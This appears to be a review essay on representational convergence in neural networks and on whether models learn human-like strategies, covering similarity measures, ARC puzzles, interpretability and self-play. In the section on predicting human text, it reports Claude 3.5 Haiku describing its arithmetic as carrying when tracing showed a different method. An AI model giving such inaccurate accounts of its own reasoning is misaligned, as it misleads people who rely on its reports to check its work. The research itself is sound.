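Two networks may have different numbers of units, and the units have no shared order, so researchers usually compare how the networks arrange the same set of inputs. A layer's response to an input is a list of numbers, one per unit, which are the coordinates of a point. Inputs that the network encodes similarly lie close together.

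Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest-neighbor similarity. For each item, they list the k closest items in each model and find what share of the two lists is the same. The score is the average of those shares. As an example, suppose two models each arrange five words along a line:

| | cat | dog | wolf | bus | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in model A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Position in model B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

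With k = 2, the neighbors are:

| Item | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| wolf | dog, cat | bus, car | 0 |
| bus | car, wolf | car, wolf | 2 |
| car | bus, wolf | bus, wolf | 2 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbors, so the score is 0.8. Even unrelated models would score 0.5 on average, because each list contains two of only four possible neighbors. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1) for n items with k neighbors each. The comparison of pictures and captions used 10 neighbors and 1,024 items, so its chance level was about 0.01.

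The score depends only on which items are neighbors. If model A's positions for the bus and car were changed to 1,000 and 1,001, the neighbor lists and the score would stay the same. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure, compares the two models' similarities between all pairs of items. In this example, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, and moving the vehicles lowers it from 0.86 to 0.72.

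### How much of the similarity is chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can look more alike even when their representations are unrelated.

The first is width, the number of units in a layer. The chance level of CKA rises with the ratio of units to items. That ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the comparison of vision and language models. The chance level of mutual nearest-neighbor similarity doesn't depend on width.

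Depth can inflate similarity scores because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers give 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 144. Since more capable models tend to be wider and deeper, raw scores could rise with capability even if the models' representations are not converging.

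Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions to the pictures, search all the layers again for the best match, and repeat this many times. This gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. The formula resembles the one for error consistency, but it subtracts a high chance score where κ subtracts the average one.

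They then repeated the comparison of Huh and colleagues with 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity to the vision models correlated with the language models' capability:

| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which rotates one arrangement to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
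| Mutual nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbors but not on how the items are arranged overall. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations between things, and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. Their claim about the overall arrangement may be slightly too strong, since a correlation of 0.45 still indicates a trend, though a much weaker one. The result for neighbors is good evidence that the original finding was more than an effect of model size.

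### Neighbors or distances?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., September 2026) objected that this comparison had changed two things at once. Mutual nearest-neighbor similarity is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain why the trend survived in one measure and mostly disappeared in the other.

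To separate the two, they needed a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted the links that two models' trees share. In the example above, both trees consist of cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–bus and bus–car, so the overlap is 4 out of 4 even though the wolf's nearest neighbors differ between the models.

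You et al. tested 204 pairs of vision and language models and applied the correction for chance. On both measures, the models in every pair were more alike than chance would predict, and similarity generally rose with model size. Pairs that scored high on one measure also scored high on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

They then added distances. Each shared neighbor or link now counted for less if the two models disagreed about its length, with a weight of

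exp(−|log(distance in A / distance in B)| / t),

after both models' distances had been put on a common scale. The smaller the tolerance t, the stricter the comparison. A 10% disagreement leaves a weight of 0.91 when t is 1, 0.39 when t is 0.1, and almost zero when t is 0.01.

| Tolerance t | Similarity remaining, neighbors | Similarity remaining, tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
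| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall is inevitable, because a stricter rule can only lower the score. For both measures, similarity also rose less with model size as the tolerance shrank, which is more informative. The local and global measures differed mainly under the strictest rule (t = 0.0001), where 89.7% of the pairs still had significant similarity between neighbors, compared with 40.2% for the tree.

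The tree is not a purely global measure, because it always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbor, and such links make up at least half of the tree. Some of the correlation of 0.968 therefore follows from how the measures are defined. Still, Gröger and colleagues had also found that a local version of CKA, which depends on distances, showed no alignment after correction. In both teams' data, models increasingly share neighbors but not exact distances. Most of the dispute comes from comparing measures that differ in more than one way.

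### What would the models be converging on?

Finding that models place the same inputs near each other doesn't show what their representations have in common. Huh and colleagues describe the target that representations converge on in terms of the probabilities of events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations cannot converge on a probability distribution, because a distribution is not itself a representation.

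The original proposal includes a more specific claim, that the similarity between a model's representations of two events should match their pointwise mutual information, log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]. This measures how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance. If each of two events occurs in 10% of scenes and both occur in 5%, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance, so the value is log 5, or about 1.6. The value is 0 for unrelated events.

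Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that this explains the convergence. The mathematical result behind the explanation applies to certain objectives that train a model to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, and its relevance to language models is less clear. Text and pictures may also differ in which things appear together. Writers may seldom mention that a banana is yellow, for example, although most color photographs of ripe bananas show it.

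Another proposal is that models agree on which attributes an object has. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents an object roughly as a sum of directions, one for each attribute. In word models, for example, the step from "woman" to "man" is roughly the same as the step from "queen" to "king".

Two networks could then both represent cats and dogs as furry animals kept as pets but give these attributes different weights. In both networks, cats would be closer to dogs than to buses, but the distances would differ. Bangachev and colleagues prove a version of this for networks in which each object has few attributes, the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular and there is little noise. This would explain why networks converge more on which objects are neighbors than on how far apart objects are.

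To test the idea, they used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-describe each representation using a small number of active features. They applied these to 30 sets of representations from text, image and combined models. The features were usually more alike across models than the original representations were, especially between text and image models. The original representations of MAE, a vision model that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, were unusually unlike those of the other models, but most of that difference disappeared in the sparse features. Its objective may therefore have changed how it arranged the information more than which attributes it encoded.

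Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models agreed more about common words than about rare ones, which is what we'd expect if more training examples reduce noise. Their largest models had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models. Sparse autoencoders also don't always isolate single attributes.

They also disagree with Gröger and colleagues about why wider models look more alike. They think extra dimensions let a network keep attribute directions further apart, which could produce a real increase in similarity. This is a fair objection to explanations based on random numbers. It is a weaker objection to the correction itself, because shuffling keeps each model's actual representations and changes only which items are paired. A real increase in similarity should remain after that correction, but for CKA most of the trend disappeared.

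### Objective, data and architecture

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the objective. Most studies compare existing models, which differ in objective, data and architecture at once. Isolating the objective's effect would require training many models that differ only in objective, and then others that differ only in data or only in architecture.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) compares the representations of 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. It tests whether two models that are relatively similar on one set are also relatively similar on another. The models were trained with three types of objective. Supervised models learn to predict labels, image-text models learn to match pictures with descriptions, and self-supervised models learn from pictures alone, for instance by matching two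 views of the same photograph.

The training objective clearly affected how consistent the similarities between models were across sets of images, while architecture and model size appeared to matter little. Similarities between self-supervised models were the most consistent, while those involving supervised models often changed from one set of images to the next. A score from one set of images may therefore be a poor guide to how alike two models are in general. Image-text models had some of the highest similarities to one another, though the study measured the consistency of similarity rather than its amount. Ciernik and colleagues also acknowledge that the attributes of their models were often correlated.

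Bangachev and colleagues measured the similarity of 435 pairs of representations. Similarity was higher when both models had trained on a lot of text or images, and when both were recent. It was also higher between two text models and lower between a text model and an image model. But text and image models differ in both objective and type of data, so the lower similarity can't be attributed to the objective alone.

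In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) held one objective fixed and varied the models' input. A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. Each model in the study had a visual encoder, which the researchers left unchanged, and a predictor, which they trained to forecast the encoder's next output. The predictors shared a basic design and objective, but the encoders differed in training and architecture. DINOv2 had been trained on pictures alone, SigLIP on pictures with text, and MAE on filling in hidden parts of pictures. These three encoders are transformers, while the fourth, ResNet, is an older type of network that scans a picture with small filters.

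After one pass through the training data, the predictors were usually less similar to one another than the encoders that supplied their input were. By the tenth pass, the predictors with transformer encoders had often become more similar to one another again, but generally not to their own encoders, so the shared objective had evidently produced some new similarity. The ResNet-based model remained far from the others. At later checkpoints, up to about the fiftieth pass, similarity no longer rose steadily.

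Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to architecture, but the ResNet-based model's weaker planning performance could explain part of it. That model succeeded 30% of the time in a navigation task called Wall, compared with 92% for the best DINOv2 version.

The studies do not establish a general ranking of the factors. Their findings differ but are compatible because they concern different outcomes. The objective had the clearest effect on whether similarities between vision models held across sets of images, while the amount and type of training data were important for the overall level of similarity. Results from the world models suggest that architecture can outweigh a shared objective.

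### Comparisons with the brain

If very different networks converge because they model the same world, brains might share some of the same representations. Huh and colleagues cite evidence of this similarity between brains and networks, along with work by Conwell and others showing that training data plays a large role in it.

López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with fMRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In 22 of them, researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the brain's response from the model's internal activity. Several studies found that larger models gave better predictions. In one, by Antonello and others, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of model size.

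Other studies complicate that finding. When Lin and colleagues measured only what training added, by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. This resembles the width problem that Gröger and colleagues found, since a formula with more inputs has more ways to fit the data. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain activity about as well as models trained on billions.

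The evidence on objectives is mixed too. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many kinds of task written as requests, improved the match between models and brains by 6% on average in one study, but had no significant benefit in another that controlled for model size. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the literature supports the Platonic hypothesis overall, but the controlled studies only weakly support the claim that greater capability brings models closer to brains.

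*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) kept the architecture fixed and varied the learning rule, the procedure that changes the weights. It tested backpropagation, three rules meant to be closer to biology, and an untrained network. Two of these three rules also changed the objective for the early layers, which did not learn from the image labels. The study compared the networks with brain data from three people who had viewed 720 pictures.

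In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the untrained network matched the brain better (correlation of 0.053) than the one trained with backpropagation (0.022). Leutenegger has since reported that this result is not robust. The difference reversed in a later analysis that put the units on a common scale, and it disappeared when the networks saw pictures at their training resolution. A single brightness value for each picture matched V1 as well as the untrained network did.

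In a later area that responds to objects, networks trained with backpropagation and two of the other rules did beat the untrained one. The trained networks did not differ significantly from each other there, even though their accuracy on the training task ranged from 39% to 75%. The networks were small and the correlations were below 0.01, so a difference between the rules could easily have gone undetected.

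### From similar representations to similar thinking

Even a perfect match in representation wouldn't show that two systems think alike. For example, if the clock and pizza networks both place the numbers on the same circle, every number has the same neighbors in both, and comparing the networks at that step would not reveal that they go on to use different algorithms.

Ciernik and colleagues found that pairs of models with more similar representations tended to have more similar accuracy on sets of images from a single domain, but this relationship was consistently weak for specialized images, such as medical scans.

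Model stitching comes closer to testing how a network uses its representations. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and check whether the combination still works. Li and colleagues joined the halves of their predictors with small trainable connectors and kept the original weights fixed. In a maze task, the first half of the DINOv2 predictor joined to the second half of the SigLIP predictor succeeded 90% of the time, while each complete model succeeded every time. On the Wall task, the combination succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the complete models.

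Other combinations failed. On the Wall task, the first half of the MAE predictor succeeded only 2% of the time with the second half of DINOv2, although the complete MAE model succeeded in more than half its attempts. The reverse combination succeeded 42% of the time. Some of these networks evidently produce information that others can use, but compatibility in one direction doesn't guarantee it in the other. A successful combination is also imperfect evidence of similar representations, since the trainable connector may account for part of the success.

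It can also be unclear what a representation refers to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a dog is present, but also when a horse is present in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes activate in error, or it might correctly represent "dog, or horse in poor light". A correlation between the state and its causes can't show which is right, because the horse is one of the causes.

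One response, associated with Ruth Millikan, is that a state represents whatever evolution gave it the function of tracking. A state that evolved to help an animal deal with dogs would then represent dogs, and its response to a horse would count as an error. Artificial networks have no such evolutionary history, so Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's account, in which learning and feedback can also give internal states a function.

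On that account, comparing neighbors gives the wrong kind of evidence for what a model represents. Researchers would need to identify the internal patterns that later parts of the network use, and show how those patterns contribute to success or failure at a task. The chance correction by Gröger and colleagues addresses a different problem from Fodor's, although Landau and Keren treat it as a practical example of Fodor's problem. The correction removes accidental agreement between models, whereas Fodor's problem would remain even if the agreement were perfect.

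The objection is strongest against the claim that models are converging on reality itself. Landau and Keren acknowledge that the hypothesis can be read more modestly, as the claim that models learn similar statistical structure from their data. That structure need not come from the world alone. People selected the pictures and wrote the captions used in the comparison, so models could agree partly because they had learned what people notice and describe.

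## Does selecting for human-like performance produce human-like strategies?

A model can learn what people notice and describe without learning how they solve problems. Whether it learns both may depend on what developers selected it for: passing human-designed tests, predicting human text, predicting human choices or matching human perception.

### Tests that people designed

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, is a collection of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet built the puzzles on ideas he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, number and simple geometry. A high score was supposed to indicate human-like reasoning.

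In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models solve abstract puzzles using the ideas behind them. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 relatively simple test items covering 16 ideas, such as inside versus outside. They asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to complete each grid and state the rule. Team members then classified each rule as intended if it used the idea behind the puzzle, unintended if it fit the examples in some other way, or incorrect if it didn't fit them. When four team members independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time.

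The models received each grid as rows of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each color. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by digit, and removing the first two. That rule fits every example, but it gave the wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colors, sort them by digit and take the second, which happened to give the right answer.

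The table shows how often each solver's grid was correct and what kind of rule accompanied the correct grids. The models could use programming tools.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
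| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of people's rules could not be classified. Excluding those rules raises it to 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, which seems unlikely, it would be 26%, almost the same as for o3 and Gemini.

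People saw the puzzles as pictures and might also have found numerical shortcuts if given digits. When o3 received pictures, it produced the right grid for 29% of the items but stated an intended rule for 40%. It often found the intended rule but failed to apply it, so accuracy can also underestimate how human-like a model's approach is.

In a separate test that doesn't depend on stated rules, Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the original ARC puzzles with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as "&" and "@". Its accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67%. A solver that worked only with objects and their positions should lose little accuracy from this change, though some of the drop could come from the difficulty of reading an unfamiliar format.

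The models also varied from one attempt to the next, and a model's score can stay stable while its approach changes. On 48 items that each model tried three times, o3 was always right or always wrong on 81% of items, but its rule always fell into the same class on only 54%. Some of the variation in class must come from the classification itself, since the annotators sometimes disagreed.

Newer models solve most of the original ARC puzzles. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five of them, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 of those puzzles. This study did not repeat the classification of stated rules. Instead, each model had to use the rule in five further ways:

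- write a program that carries it out;
- judge whether five new examples follow it;
- invent a new example;
- repair a faulty example;
- work backward from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The models produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. This gap is good evidence that grid accuracy overstates what a model can do with a rule. Because requiring five passes lowers any score, and the study has no comparable results for people, it is weak evidence that the model's rule differs from a person's.

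The extra tests revealed differences that grid scores did not show. Gemini and Claude had similar grid scores, but the share of puzzles on which Gemini passed all five tests was 20.6 percentage points higher than Claude's. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

The study also reports that models frequently contradict a rule they have correctly written as a program. When the program was correct and another answer was wrong, the two agreed 21% of the time. Low agreement is to be expected here, because a correct program will disagree with almost any wrong answer. Each test also ran in a fresh session, so the model had to infer the rule again and may have inferred a different one.

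Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, on the same 16 ideas. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Unintended rules would produce this pattern, since a shortcut that works on one grid can fail on the next. Careless execution would too, because a model that knew the right rule but had a 10% chance of error on each grid would solve all ten only about 35% of the time.

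Results from a much smaller network, trained only on these puzzles, give some support to the first explanation. The network completely solved 2% of the puzzles when it had three examples of each to learn from, and 58% when it had 24. More examples leave fewer wrong rules that fit, as the argument about constrained tasks predicts.

Mondorf and colleagues also measured how Qwen's internal activity grouped the puzzles. Each puzzle had two labels, one for the operation involved, such as recoloring or moving an object, and one for the idea it was meant to test. For each type of label, they measured how often a puzzle lay closer to one with the same label than to one with a different label, where chance is 50%. At the layer with the clearest grouping, the figure was 73% for operation and 64.5% for idea. The small network, which had never seen human text, also grouped puzzles more by operation (86%)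 than by idea (71%), so this pattern can arise without training on it.

It's unclear whether the models' groupings of the puzzles differ from human ones. A person given the list of 16 ideas matched 97% of the puzzles to the intended idea, but the study didn't ask people which puzzles seemed alike. It also didn't establish that the models rely on these groupings when they solve a puzzle.

On this evidence, human-designed tests only loosely constrain which strategies a model uses. They eliminate methods that give wrong answers on the included items, but not shortcuts that give the right grid.

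### Predicting human text

Beger and colleagues treated the rules that models stated for ConceptARC tasks as reasonable evidence of how the models worked, because the rules matched the models' own grids in more than 90% of cases. But a study of arithmetic shows how an explanation can match a model's output and still be false about how the model produced it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds two-digit numbers. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, built from "features" that often respond to recognizable properties, such as a number ending in 6. They then mapped how the features influenced one another in producing an answer. Because the substitute only approximates the model, they tested maps of this kind by suppressing or replacing features in the original model and checking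 whether its output changed as expected.

For 36 + 59, the map shows two parallel paths. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other looks up the last digit, since numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced this longer conversation as well and found that the same parallel paths had produced 95. Carrying also gives 95, so comparing the explanation with the output would not expose the error.

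Typical mistakes might not expose a difference in method either. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85. A model whose rough estimate came out at 89 instead of 92 would also get 85, the nearest number ending in 5. So a person and a model could have high error consistency even if they use different methods.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learns to add through weight changes that improve its answers. Human text contains many descriptions of carrying, but an objective that rewards correct prediction doesn't require the model to use that method.

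The parallel method also suits the objective, because training on next-word prediction favors components that work across many kinds of document. Schools, by contrast, teach a procedure that children can carry out on paper. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is active in astronomical tables and lists of references, wherever such a sum helps to predict the next digit. In one reference, the model used it to predict the year, 1995, from the journal's volume number, 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998.

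This doesn't show that the method is foreign to people. Like many people, the model has memorized sums of single digits, and people can estimate too. Lindsey and colleagues compared the model with standard written procedures, not with people answering 36 + 59 in their heads. Their technique also gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished commercial model, so its later training could have shaped how it adds.

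Training a model to predict text can also give it more than one method for solving the same problem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it identified the state as Texas and the capital of Texas as Austin. In parallel with those two steps, it also used a shortcut to the same answer.

A later study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), found a broader resemblance to people. According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialized processes that work separately and outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all of them. The study looked for something that plays the workspace's role in models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

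They began with representations that the model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in activity at one layer would alter the words the model produces then or later. For each layer it computes

J = average of (change in final activity / change in activity at that layer),

where the final activity is what determines the next word. The average runs over positions in the text and a thousand prompts, which separates a general readiness to say a word from its role in one sentence. If a pattern of activity makes the model more likely to say "Spanish" across many contexts, the lens labels that pattern "Spanish".

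*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers edited these patterns, replacing "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. When asked about the passage, the model gave its language as French, the word for hello as "Bonjour" and the old currency as the franc. But when it continued the text, it kept writing in Spanish, so the edit affected flexible reasoning but not routine word prediction.

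These representations account for less than 10% of the variation in activity in any layer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them, the model still produced fluent text but performed poorly on more complex reasoning. Information used only for routine prediction, such as the number of characters in a line, was normally not among these representations, but it appeared there when a task explicitly required it.

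Nobody designed this division into the model. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, think it emerged because it is useful for flexible planning. It was already present after pretraining, before later training gave the model the perspective of a helpful assistant. Text prediction was therefore enough to produce it, but this doesn't show whether the model acquired it from traces of human thought in the text or because any system that has to reason flexibly benefits from it.

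The resemblance is also limited to function. Brain activity circulates in loops, while a language model passes activity forward through its layers and can feed back only the words it has produced. The brain's workspace is thought to depend on specialized cells with long connections, while the model uses the same units for information it can put into words and for other information. Human working memory usually holds three or four items. The first estimate of the model's capacity was about 25 concepts, although later analysis suggested around six coherent ideas. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture and take no position on whether it has subjective experience.

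The lens also makes the workspace's contents look human because it labels activity with words from the model's vocabulary. It can detect only what those words capture, and most of the model's activity falls outside that. The workspace could therefore be full of recognizable concepts while the computation in the rest of the model is unfamiliar.

The editing experiments link the model's reports to its reasoning and the addition study finds a false report, but these results are compatible because they concern different kinds of report. A model can have access to a result, such as the language of a passage, without having access to the process that produced it. Dehaene and Naccache point out that people have the same limitation. In choice blindness experiments, for example, people give reasons for choices they did not make. Dehaene and Naccache add that the parallel needs more evidence. If it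 holds, the false account of carrying is a human-like failure, but it would still mislead someone who relies on it to check the model's method.

Training on text imitation made the model's descriptions more like human ones and may have contributed to a human-like division between flexible and routine processing. It did not determine how the model adds, and the method the model learned differs from the one it describes.

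### Predicting human choices

Fitting models to behavioural data might seem a more direct way to obtain human strategies. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an existing language model to predict people's choices in Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. It covers 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices.

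The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also generalized to familiar experiments with new cover stories, altered task structures, and new subject areas. After training, its internal activity corresponded more closely to human brain activity.

These tests differ in how much they reveal about method. Suppose people in a game with two buttons repeat a choice 90% of the time after a reward and 40% of the time after no reward. A table containing those two numbers would predict new players' choices quite well, whatever thought process produced those choices. It would still work if the game had a new story in which the buttons were planets. Adding a third button is a harder test, because the table doesn't include which of the other two buttons a player will switch to. Success on this harder test therefore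 rules out simple lookup, but many different methods could still produce it.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour, not of cognition, because it includes no account of the mechanisms of thought. The same training could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, including data that did not come from people. If so, a good fit to human choices is weak evidence that the model shares the processes behind them.

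The paper anticipates the reply that Centaur is simply a very good model that predicts behaviour without needing cognitive mechanisms. This defense is reasonable if the aim is to forecast choices or try out an experiment before recruiting participants, but it doesn't answer the criticism if the aim is to explain how people choose. Still, Centaur may have human-like mechanisms even though none were proposed, because training could have produced them without anyone specifying them.

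The closer match with brain activity is relevant but doesn't settle the question, because different algorithms can use similar representations, as in the clock and pizza networks. Stronger evidence would come from tracing Centaur's internal steps, as Lindsey and colleagues did for addition, or from experiments in which rival accounts of human choice predict different behaviour. So far, this kind of training has made outputs more human-like, but we don't know whether the underlying strategies are human-like too.

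### Matching human perception

Vision researchers have tried to train networks on something closer to the strategy itself. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) divides the strategy for recognizing an object into where the important features are in the picture and how the viewer combines them into a decision. A network could name every object correctly while relying on parts of the picture that people ignore.

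*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel et al., 2022) used three sets of human data to compare the visual strategies of people with those of 84 networks trained to label ImageNet photographs. The more accurate networks were generally less aligned with human strategies, so selecting for labels that people had chosen did not select for the way people recognize objects. The more accurate networks may also have differed in size and design, so their accuracy may not have caused their lower alignment.

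Fel and colleagues then changed the objective with a "neural harmonizer", which rewards a network for relying on the same parts of a picture as people do, as well as for choosing the correct label. It improved both alignment with people and accuracy, so the two do not have to conflict. Ordinary training had not rewarded networks for using the features that people use. Accuracy may have improved because human attention data steers a network away from features that go with a label only by coincidence, such as a background that often appears behind one kind of animal.

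Checking whether a person and a network rely on the same parts of an image goes further than checking their answers, but the two could still use different methods. Both could rely on a dog's face, for example, with the person using its outline and the network using the texture of its fur.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler and colleagues trained on human judgments of similarity instead. People organize concepts in a hierarchy, from fine distinctions between breeds of dog to broad ones between animals and vehicles, and vision models don't capture all of these levels accurately. The researchers first trained a "teacher" model to imitate the human judgments, then transferred the structure of its representations to other pretrained vision models.

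The adjusted models matched human similarity judgments more closely, including how uncertain people were about them. They also did better on a range of other tasks and were more robust on images unlike those in their training data. As with the harmonizer, becoming more human-like improved performance, which counts against the idea that human constraints only limit a network.

Training on human similarity judgments mainly affects which pictures a network places near each other, not what later layers do with that arrangement. Agreeing with people about which of three pictures is the odd one out also doesn't guarantee high error consistency with them.

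Of the four kinds of selection, training on perception gives the clearest evidence that networks move toward human strategies, at least in what they attend to and what they treat as similar. It may also make networks more like one another, since they all approach the same human target. This isn't guaranteed, because two networks can each move closer to human judgments while still differing from them in opposite ways.

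## What do systems learn when human examples are removed?

Training a network on human perception pushes it to perceive as people do. In self-play, a program has no human examples to match and learns a game only from its rules and the results of games against itself. Go and chess allow an unusually well-controlled comparison, because researchers have trained similar networks on the same game with and without human examples.

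The results bear on two easily confused claims: that systems trained without human examples find strategies people don't use, and that such systems use a greater variety of strategies. If all self-taught programs played the same unfamiliar opening, only the first claim would be true.

### Learning Go from its rules

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. Its network had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo Zero, announced the following year (DeepMind, 2017), started from random play and trained without human games.

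Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the program improves with nothing to copy:

1. The network gives each possible move a probability and predicts who will win.
2. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore 1,600 possible continuations and counts how often it goes through each move. The counts usually favor stronger moves than the network's first guesses.
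3. The program chooses a move from the search results, and play continues until the game ends.
4. Training brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's, and its prediction closer to the actual result.

The better network then makes the next search better. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduces

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the predicted result, p is the network's probability for a move, π is the search's probability for it, and the sum runs over all moves. Suppose the network gives move A 60% and move B 40%, but the search finds a flaw in A and spends 80% of its effort on B. The second part of the error is then 0.84, and it falls to 0.50 once the network also gives B 80%.

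This objective does not reward moves for resembling human play. People still supplied the rules, the scoring system and the network design, along with the knowledge that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing important.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in amateur human games. They then tested how often each network's first choice matched the move a professional had played:

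| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| Self-taught for 3 days | 49.0% |
| Larger network, self-taught for 40 days | 51.3% |

The human-trained network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. The percentages alone are modest evidence for that, because a program that played in a human style without the human mistakes would also be worse at predicting human moves. The self-taught networks also still agreed with professionals about half the time, and the larger, stronger network agreed more often than the smaller one.

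It's also hard to tell how much the human examples held the other programs back. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, but the two had different designs. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, because it used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It lost 89 games to 11 against the larger version of AlphaGo Zero. However, Master also used hand-designed board features, so the human games may not explain the whole gap.

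After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of influence, territory and keeping groups of stones alive. It also rediscovered at least five of the standard corner sequences, called joseki, that professionals play. At 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was a 3-3 invasion common in professional games, but it later switched to a new variation. Several of the sequences it eventually preferred were previously unknown.

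AlphaGo Zero also learned some things in a different order from people. People learn early about ladders, which are chains of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in training. A strong player would therefore learn much of what people know about Go from the game itself, but the human order of learning and some favorite sequences are less inevitable.

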